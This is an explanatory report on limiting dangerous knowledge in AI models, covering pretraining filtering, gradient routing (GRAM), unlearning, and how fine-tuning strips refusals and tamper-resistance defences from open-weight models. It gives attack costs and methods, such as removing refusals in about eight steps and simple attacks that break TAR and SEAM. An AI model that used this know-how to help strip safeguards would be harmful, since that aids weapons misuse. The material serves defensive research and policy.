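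How much this matters depends on what the user could have done without the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool gains little from the model. Their argument is good for a small model answering one question from one page, but weaker for current agents, which can find and compare hundreds of papers that a novice couldn't follow.

For a hosted model, the same weakness could be useful. The provider could train a filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive documents only when an approved scientist is using it.

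The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology rather than just leaving them ignorant. They had another AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the training data. This often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

### What AI companies have tried

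Anthropic ran a similar experiment in the same month, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model scored 30.8% on hazardous questions, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered one. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

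(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Tests of code, prose and general knowledge showed no significant drop. The unfiltered model knew so little to begin with that the result is hard to extend to a stronger one, and the researchers left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

Filters are hard to test in advance. The classifier that did best on artificial examples was a large model following written rules. When the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter.

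Anthropic has since decided not to rely on data filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons. It found that removing only the most specific material had little effect, and it expected that removing enough to be effective would make its models much less useful to scientists.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for the open-weight model it released in August 2025, according to a company document that Fortune (2025) quotes. OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders can't tell how well this worked. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the large AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

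### Filtering words instead of documents

Dropping whole documents is crude because few documents are about only one thing. A news story about a cancelled festival may contain two sentences on the disease that caused the cancellation. The filter must either keep the story, which teaches the model some medicine, or drop it and lose the rest of its content. Scattered fragments do add up, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

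In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens from the training data. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can mean a disease or a computer program. They replaced flagged tokens with a placeholder, so the model never trained on them. In a milder version, the flagged tokens stayed in the text, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because their models were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring.

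With the placeholder, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With whole documents filtered instead, the equivalent was only about 1/30. The token-filtered models did no better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology and not measurably worse at other subjects.

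The model with hidden tokens was also easier to control. After being trained to decline medical questions, it declined them twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. After the same training, the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

To catch up with an unfiltered model on medical text through fine-tuning, the model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. In this test, the kind of filtering used in *Deep Ignorance* was only slightly harder to undo than unlearning.

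Wrong labels are a serious problem for any filter. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks remotely medical, but the model then gets worse at other subjects too.

### Confining a topic to one part of the network

Another approach keeps the sensitive text in the training data but controls where the model stores what it learns. For each batch of text, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) describes selective gradient masking (SGTM), which reserves a small part of every layer for one topic. When text is labelled "biology", SGTM sets the gradient to zero for all the other weights, so only the reserved ones change. For text that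 is clearly about something else, it switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The researchers tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. After they removed the biology part, restoring the model's knowledge of biology to normal took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 for a model edited with RMU. A model trained on strictly filtered data also took 350 steps. The strict filter had also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and SGTM kept more of the knowledge in them, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5% to 6%.

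SGTM's main advantage is that it works even when some labels are missing. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled, so a filter would have let all of it through. After SGTM, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in Spanish, it apparently also absorbs most of what the model learns from the unlabelled Spanish.

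### Training against the removed text

*DETER* filters out the most medical fifth of the training data, then uses the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on some of these documents. The ordinary steps in between presumably repair much of the damage to its performance on other subjects.

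Such a model with 113 million parameters needed three times as many medical fine-tuning tokens as a filtered model to match an unfiltered one. With a billion parameters, it needed 20 times as many. The larger model was a little worse than the filtered one at general questions and somewhat worse at biology.

The table shows how many millions of tokens of text each kind of model needed to catch up. Both studies measured this by how well the model predicted text on the removed subject.

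| | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1 billion parameters (*DETER*) |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 85 to 92 | 0.10 |
| RMU | 13 | 0.15 (on top of filtering) |
| Token filtering | not tested | 0.23 |
| The study's own method | 92 | 2.09 |

Plain filtering withstood more than 800 times as many tokens of an attacker's training in one study as in the other, so a multiple such as "seven times" or "20 times" means little outside its own experiment. One reason may be that the attacker in the medical study chose the most efficient training settings for each model. Another may be that the models in that study had learned mostly from web pages and could improve quickly on research papers by learning their style.

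At about 6,000 tokens a paper, 2.09 million tokens is roughly 350 papers, which anyone could download in an afternoon. But predicting medical papers well is different from knowing medicine, and the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical exam questions when the attack ended.

### GRAM: one module for each field

All these methods produce a model with a fixed gap in its knowledge, so a developer needs another model for approved virologists. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which Roland and colleagues proposed in July 2026, produce many versions of a model from one training run.

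Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which carries information from one word to another, and an MLP block, which processes each word's list of numbers separately. GRAM keeps a full-sized MLP block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each dual-use field. In the main experiment there were four, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. If *h* is the list of numbers that enters the block, the output is

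*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*h*) + *m*₅*E*₅(*h*)

*E*₁ is the core, which is always on. *E*₂ to *E*₅ are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

Suppose the next batch of training text comes from virology papers. GRAM turns on the virology module, and the core and the module predict the text together. The module learns from every such batch, but the core learns from only about half of them. The other three modules are off and don't change. The core can therefore contribute its general knowledge of English and chemistry, while the details about viruses build up mostly in the module.

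The core learns from every batch of ordinary web text. In about a fifth of these batches, GRAM also turns on one module at random, so that the model's general ability won't depend on which modules are running. After pretraining, the provider can serve the model with *m*₂ set to 1 for a vaccine laboratory and 0 for everyone else. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each.

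### The compute ratio

Developers usually measure a model in training by its loss, which is lower the better it predicts text. Loss is hard to interpret because it falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so a tiny difference near the end may represent weeks of work. Roland and colleagues convert it into a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data as a baseline, and note its loss at every step. Then

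compute ratio = (step at which the baseline had the tested model's loss) / (step at which the baseline finished)

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and its loss on virology is 2.5 after 12,000 steps and 2.4 at the end. A model with a virology loss of 2.5 has a compute ratio of 12,000 / 20,000 = 0.6. It predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training. Much of any paper is ordinary English, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean the model has learned 60% of the virology.

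The researchers first tested GRAM on children's stories, using a model with 26 million parameters. Topics such as alien encounters took the place of the dual-use fields. MaxEnt, in the last row of the table, is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be uncertain about the removed topics.

| | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
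| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column, and it took one training run instead of five. Fine-tuning brought the MaxEnt model almost back to the baseline.

### From 800 million to 5 billion parameters

The same pattern appeared in a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each of the four fields. Turning off a module removed its field about as well as never training on that field, and general performance stayed close to the baseline. An attacker with half a million tokens recovered most of what MaxEnt had suppressed, but much less from GRAM or the filtered models.

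GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. The researchers took the labels off a random half of the training data and had GRAM process the unlabelled text with every module on. The removed fields then had a compute ratio of 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering. But a real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of document, such as papers in rare languages, rather than a random selection. Roland and colleagues list this as a question for later work.

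In a simpler method, the developer trains a model on filtered data and then trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each field. This did nearly as well in the main test, but the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once, and the method handled missing labels no better than filtering did. A company with good labels and only one or two sensitive fields might still prefer this method.

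In the last experiment, the researchers trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models had lower compute ratios on the removed fields, and an attacker recovered less by fine-tuning them. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, except at 5 billion parameters, where it did better than expected on the field it was supposed to keep. The researchers attribute this exception to their training settings. They trained the two largest sizes only once.

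This trend is encouraging, but there are two reasons not to rely on it too much. First, the attacker had the same half-million tokens at every size while the training data grew a hundredfold, so the attack became relatively weaker. Second, the compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size. In absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge, the bigger models were still better than the smaller ones at the removed fields. The tolerable level of harm, τ, is absolute, so bigger models can fall further behind their baselines and still exceed it.

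### Access control inside the model

Refusal training and filters affect only what a model will say, whereas GRAM would make access a property of the model itself. If *S*(*u*) is the set of modules that user *u* has permission to use, the service becomes

answer(*u*, *x*) = *M* with only the modules in *S*(*u*) switched on, applied to *x*

A stranger could jailbreak this model and still get poor answers about viruses, because the version they can use lacks most of that knowledge. The provider could also relax its filters for that field, which would prevent many mistaken refusals for ordinary users.

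GRAM still needs the identity check. A criminal who takes over a vaccine laboratory's account would get the laboratory's modules. A thief who copies all the weights would get every module, unless the developer stores the sensitive ones somewhere else.

A developer could also delete the modules and publish the rest of the weights. AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic and so has an interest in promoting it, reports in *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the research as a promising way to make open models safer. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that GRAM hasn't been applied to any production model and that the company is "not sure it ever will be". Nobody has yet turned a GRAM model into a chatbot, and post-training might weaken the separation between the core and the modules.

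### What biologists would lose

GRAM's modules, like the filters, divide knowledge by field, but the harmful and useful parts of a field often appear in the same papers. The cybersecurity module was trained on research about security, networks and operating systems, which helps people defend computers as well as attack them. Turning it off for everyone without clearance also denies it to students who want to become security engineers. Anthropic calls this the deeper problem, and accepts that some dual-use skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

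A developer that hosts its model can restore the virology module for an approved biologist. If the developer publishes the weights without the module, the biologist has to teach the model virology by fine-tuning, as an attacker would, and every improvement in tamper resistance makes that harder for both of them. The biologist has some advantages, including better data and no need to hide, but a filtered open model is still a bit like a cipher in that the same restrictions apply to everyone who has the weights.

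It is also uncertain whether these methods will keep knowledge out of stronger models. The largest model in these studies had 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as a trillion-parameter model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the related concern that future models could work out the missing knowledge.

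That worry is probably more serious for hacking, where experiments are quick, than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. Much of laboratory biology consists of such facts, but building an exploit also takes general programming skill, which no developer will filter out.

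## What fine-tuning does to safeguards on open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every control that runs on its own servers. Users can run the model without the filters, which are separate programs, and nobody checks who the users are or sees what they ask. They can also train the model further. The only safeguards left are those in the weights, and someone who spends enough can undo any of them.

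### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August, because it has no way to recall copies people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people download the model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

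The safeguards in a downloaded model also stay as they were on the day of release. Anthropic could add a new classifier to Fable 5 after a jailbreak, but nobody can do that for copies on other people's computers. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and researchers publish better attacks, so the attacker's budget, *B* in the definition of separability, buys more each year. A model that meets both conditions at release may therefore fail one two years later.

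Altered copies tend to follow a major release. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. By August, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, had cited three "uncensored" versions of R1 or of smaller models derived from it. One came from the search company Perplexity, which wanted to remove Chinese political censorship, so people can have good reasons for removing refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. Altered image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

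Many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but one skilled person can remove them and share the result with everybody else. Bengio and colleagues also warn that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in closed models that resemble it.

### Why refusals disappear first

Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training changes so little. It teaches a model when to withhold what it has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper that describes what fine-tuning usually adds as a "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. They trained each of their own models on 550 billion tokens, which is where the models learned their biology. A thousand fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens each can be enough to change how a model behaves, and they total half a million tokens, about a millionth as many.

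An attacker therefore only has to train the model to stop refusing, not teach it anything about viruses. When OpenAI's researchers did this to gpt-oss, the model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its score on a difficult science test. The models that Proud and Fram attacked lost most of their refusals within eight fine-tuning steps, the fewest measured.

People can also remove safeguards by accident. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its customer emails may weaken the model's refusals without noticing, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that seemed safe.

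### The price of each safeguard

Fine-tuning can also undo safeguards that go deeper than refusals, but this takes more work. Tamper resistance is in effect the amount of work needed for the easiest successful attack. The table lists five cases, from least work to most, with one figure for each.

| What the developer did | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | 8 steps of fine-tuning (Proud and Fram) |
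| Unlearning | 8 examples, to regain half of the lost skill (Proud and Fram) |
| Data filtering | 0.10 million tokens (*DETER*) |
| Suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens (*DETER*) |
| Published no model at all | About 20,000 million tokens, to train one from the beginning (*DETER*) |

The last three figures are comparable because they are all for models with about a billion parameters. Undoing the filter took about 1/200,000 as much text as training the model, and undoing the suppression took about 1/10,000. The first two figures are in other units, and they don't show by themselves that refusals are easier to remove than unlearning is to reverse. Refusals come first because an attacker can remove them without any training.

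The order of the entries in the table is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood far more training than the filtered model in the table.

All but the last of these prices are low in dollar terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing, so a run ten times as long would cost about $500. Finding suitable text and knowing how to fine-tune a model may be larger obstacles, though coding agents can now do much of the technical work.

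A price like this can still stop most people. Suppose a thousand people want to misuse a model: 900 would do no more than download it, 90 would spend up to $100, and ten would spend up to $10,000. A safeguard that costs $50 to undo stops 900 people, and one that costs $500 stops 990. But if one of the remaining ten publishes an altered copy, the safeguard no longer stops anyone. A group planning an attack might prefer to keep its copy private, so the number of people stopped is probably somewhere in between.

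### Viruses left out of genome and protein models

Biologists use models that work on DNA or proteins instead of text, and developers usually publish the weights. One of the best known is Evo 2, which predicts DNA sequences. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, to make it less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

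*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this safeguard withstood fine-tuning. It failed when the model was fine-tuned on viruses from one genus, a group of closely related species, and tested on another virus from that genus. After less than an hour of computing on one high-end chip, the model predicted the unseen virus's genome about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. Fine-tuning helped much less when the test virus came from a different genus in the same family. In one such test the model's uncertainty fell by about 20% but was still higher than for the harmless DNA, and in another it didn't fall significantly.

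They also tested whether the model could rank mutations by their effect on a virus. A score of 0 means the ranking has no relation to laboratory measurements, and 1 means it matches them perfectly. Fine-tuning raised Evo 2's score from 0.034 to 0.164, much closer to the score of a protein model whose developers hadn't filtered out viruses. Both scores are low, so the attacker recovers only a weak ability. Some of the information was already in Evo 2 before fine-tuning, presumably because viruses have a lot in common with the organisms in its training data.

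Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so we can't tell what share of the lost ability fine-tuning restored. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, avoided this problem by training protein models from scratch, some on data with viral proteins and some on data without them. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their handling of other proteins almost unchanged, and the gap grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then closed nearly all of it. At the researchers' computing prices, fully restoring the ability to predict viral sequences cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, $14 for one with 650 million, and between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion.

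The cost of undoing such a filter rose roughly in proportion to model size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. At that rate, undoing one in a trillion-parameter model would cost about $20,000. This is a guess well beyond the evidence, and language models may behave differently. But it suggests that as models grow, the cost could become a serious obstacle to an amateur while remaining minor for a government.

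Maiwald and colleagues found that the models needed data on a particular family of viruses to become good at predicting that family's proteins. Data on other families didn't give them this ability. Restricting access to the most dangerous data might therefore protect open models as well as closed ones. Most of the relevant data for protein models is already public, so restrictions would mainly help with data that scientists haven't yet released.

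### Defences designed to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers have tried to train resistance into the weights. In a method called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights to make the next attack less successful. Roughly, training reduces

average of *H*(*a*(*M*)) over the simulated attacks + λ × damage to ordinary abilities

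where λ sets how heavily the damage counts. Another method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model. It shapes the weights so that a training step that improves the model's harmful answers makes its ordinary answers worse.

When OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace and colleagues listed methods of this kind among those developers would need to release future models safely. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested two of these methods, TAR and SEAM, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). They used two well-known attacks that need little compute and no training. Across several models and three sets of harmful requests, the attacks raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after the more effective attack.

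| | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made hardly any difference once the attack began. TAR did noticeably better, although the TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack. The test favored the attacker because it counted a request as a success if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, but ten variants chosen in advance still reached 85% of the full success rate on average.

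Both defences depend on the attacker having to teach the model something. A model that learned about weapons in pretraining needs no teaching, so the attacker can skip the step that TAR and SEAM make difficult. TAR also lowers the average success of the attacks its developer thought to simulate, whereas the definition of separability depends on the most successful of all possible attacks.

Kuo and colleagues propose an extra stage of training that makes their own attacks 10% to 20% less successful, a modest gain. The defences also hinder legitimate users, because the protected models generally followed ordinary instructions less well. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it needs a lot of computing, is hard to get working, and had damaged models' fluency in earlier tests.

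*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even completely removing knowledge from a model wouldn't show that it resists tampering, because what a model contains doesn't establish how fast it learns. Of two people who know no Portuguese, the one who speaks Spanish will learn it sooner. Similarly, a good general knowledge of chemistry and biology can help a filtered model relearn what was removed. A developer therefore has to measure how quickly the model relearns a subject and can't infer this from a low test score.

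A newer defence accepts that attackers will remove the refusals and tries to spoil the answers they get. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft project, describes an altered model that still answers dangerous questions fluently but gets essential details wrong. Across eight models, between 51% and 90% of the answers contained a fatal flaw. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong may waste months on them. But on one model, comparing 64 answers to the same question produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests. The tests also mostly concerned attackers with no other source of reliable information. An attacker who can check the answers, or who asks the model to judge a list of candidates as Proud and Fram did with capital cities, would probably do better.

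### Second thoughts about filtering

Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study with Stephen Casper, wrote in autumn 2026 that filtering alone is insufficient for open weights, since attackers can fine-tune the model on the missing subject or put the material in the prompt. The study had reported both weaknesses, but O'Brien now worries that it was too optimistic and should have given them more prominence.

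O'Brien had also changed position on the study's argument that someone with a search tool gains little from a model. By 2026 O'Brien, an experienced programmer, was getting a great deal of help from Claude agents that ran experiments day and night. O'Brien had concluded that the argument applied only to the chatbots of 2025. O'Brien wants developers to invest in tamper-resistant methods now, but admits that the science seems very hard.

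One critic reasonably asked which companies treat filtering as a complete solution. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data but still attacked the model before publishing it, and Anthropic has decided not to rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons. Another critic argued that companies which advertise filtering tend to publish a weaker model under the same name as their best one, so little is at stake. O'Brien cited Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, and the critic predicted that Moonshot would publish weights less impressive than the model it had demonstrated. AISI's finding that the open model performed about as well as Mythos 5 counts against that prediction.

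O'Brien's conclusion seems right for any attacker with a few thousand dollars and some patience. Filtering is still useful, because a filtered model is harder to misuse than one protected only by refusals. But it would be a mistake to publish a model that would be dangerous without filtering and rely on the filtering to keep it safe.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers can avoid that mistake by testing, before release, how dangerous a capable attacker could make their model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one as good from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as that attacker would, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

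OpenAI compared the results with its threshold for "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For reference, it used o3, a closed OpenAI model it had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

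In hacking, the extra training raised the model's scores on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. No model in the study, including o3, could complete any of five practice networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from mistakes that had little to do with security, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on approaches that were working.

The study also gives some evidence that OpenAI's data filtering had little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. This result fits Anthropic's experience that mild filtering achieves little.

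OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High in either field even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the model.

This is a much better test than counting how often the released model refuses, because it measures what the model can do once the refusals are gone. It has limits, some of which Wallace and colleagues list. Their training data was fairly small and their software tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the answer, although it brought in an outside organisation for part of the testing. And o3 isn't quite the right comparison for an open model, because OpenAI could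 withdraw o3 or add filters to it, which it can't do with gpt-oss.

The reassuring results in hacking are now badly out of date. In August 2025, every model OpenAI had evaluated was well below High in that field. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the level above High. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra's weights aren't public. But if open models stayed four to seven months behind in hacking, the gap AISI estimated in July, an open model would match Astra's skill between about January and April 2027.

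Developers have since worked hard to fix the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, such as poor use of time and tools, because ordinary customers wanted them fixed too. An attacker who starts with a good open model from late 2026 no longer has to overcome them. The gpt-oss study's method is still sound, but a developer today would have to repeat the study and might well get a different result.

### When a similar model is already public

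The main argument for publishing anyway is that a new release adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable model. Suppose it costs $20,000 to restore a dangerous skill in one model, while another open model of the same ability is protected only by refusals, which cost almost nothing to remove. An attacker will use the second model, so withholding the first would deprive legitimate users of it without stopping anyone.

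Because nobody can recall a published model, this baseline never falls. No single country controls it, either. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, so an American company that keeps its weights private doesn't remove the alternatives. Publishing also has benefits that have to be weighed against the harms. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

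The argument was fairly strong for gpt-oss. The study's comparison was even biased against the model, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be harmful but compared it with other open models as their developers had released them. If OpenAI had trained those models the same way, they would probably have scored higher and the difference would have been smaller.

However, the argument depends on the models being comparable, and test scores can miss differences that matter to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention two such differences, how easy a model is to fine-tune and how often it produces made-up information. A new model that scores no higher than an old one but runs on a much cheaper computer would also make the same ability available to more people.

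The small steps that Bengio and colleagues warned about can also add up quickly. Suppose the most dangerous open model scores 20 on some harmful task, the highest tolerable score is 40, and each new release scores 3 points more than the last. Every developer can truthfully say its model adds only 3 points, yet the seventh release scores 41. Wallace and colleagues saw this danger in their own reasoning and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

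By autumn 2026, people were publicly disputing where the limit should be. According to the *Media Monitor* summary, Anthropic argued in September that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to develop more open models. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open ones run on.

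The marginal-risk argument is weakest for the first developer to release an open model at a new level of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests, so Moonshot couldn't say that people could already download a model that did as well on those tests. The next developer to release a model that good will be able to cite Kimi.

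## Whether AI controls are easier to defend than encryption controls

A person can oppose exceptional access to encrypted messages and still want governments or companies to restrict AI models. The argument for holding both views has four steps:

1. Weakening encryption for some people weakens it for everyone.
2. The provider of a hosted model can withhold harmful help from some users while the rest keep most of the benefit.
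3. The harm that AI could do may be far larger than the harm that encryption hides.
4. Controls on AI therefore cost people less protection for each harm they prevent.

The conclusion compares what a control costs with what it achieves. Let *L* be what legitimate users lose, *n* the number of people who would otherwise misuse the technology, *h* the average harm each would do, and *s* the share of them who would do it anyway by some other means. Then

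cost per unit of harm prevented = *L* / (*n* × (1 − *s*) × *h*)

Nobody has measured privacy, lost work and lives in a common unit, so the formula can't settle the question. But it shows that the conclusion needs more than the three premises. Even with a small *L* and a large *h*, a control achieves little if nearly everyone it stops can go elsewhere. Raising *s* from 50% to 95% cuts the harm prevented by nine-tenths, while legitimate users lose as much as before.

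The firmest premise is that encryption can't be weakened for some people without weakening it for others. This holds for key escrow, and it held for export-grade keys, which the US government meant for foreigners but which ended up endangering Americans. It doesn't hold for every police method, since breaking into one suspect's phone doesn't weaken other people's encryption.

Exceptional access also creates a new vulnerability, which withholding an AI model usually doesn't. Thieves can steal an escrow key and use it to attack people who were safe before. A security team that can't use a new model is no easier to attack than it was, unless its attackers have since got better tools.

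### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, an order from the US Department of Commerce inadvertently tested the premise about hosted models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time.

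The order was a response to the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It said that if such flaws justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic does think the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process.

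There is a case for the order. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes a frontier model as the kind of dual-use capability that export controls exist to govern. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking skills, the cautious course was to stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. That caution makes sense for weights that are about to be published, because publication can't be undone. The argument is less persuasive for a hosted model, whose provider can add a filter within days and close accounts in the meantime.

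On 27 June Anthropic announced that the government had let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a selected group, MeriTalk reports. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

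### Why everyone lost access

A rule about foreigners had also taken the models away from Americans. The result resembles what cryptographers warn about, a restriction meant for some people that falls on everyone, but the cause was different. Anthropic's servers can refuse one account while serving another, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality, and the order gave it no time to build one.

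Within about two weeks, Anthropic was serving Mythos 5 to some organisations and not to others. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Selective access was therefore feasible, and the rule was the main reason for the total shutdown. The designers of a cipher could not have restricted access to it selectively, however much notice they were given.

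Hundreds of millions of people can use chatbots partly because companies don't require them to prove their identity. Any rule that depends on who the user is, rather than what they ask, requires the provider to identify everyone it serves, including people who only want a recipe.

Nationality is also a poor way to separate harm from benefit. Suppose 100 million people use a model, 70 million of them foreign nationals, and one user in 100,000 is an attacker in both groups. Shutting everyone out would stop 1,000 attackers, and shutting out only the foreigners would stop 700. Either way, about 100,000 people lose the model for each attacker stopped. Nationality helps only if attackers are more common among foreigners. That may be true, since American police can arrest an American hacker more easily than a Russian one, but the order covered Canadian hospitals as well as Russian criminals.

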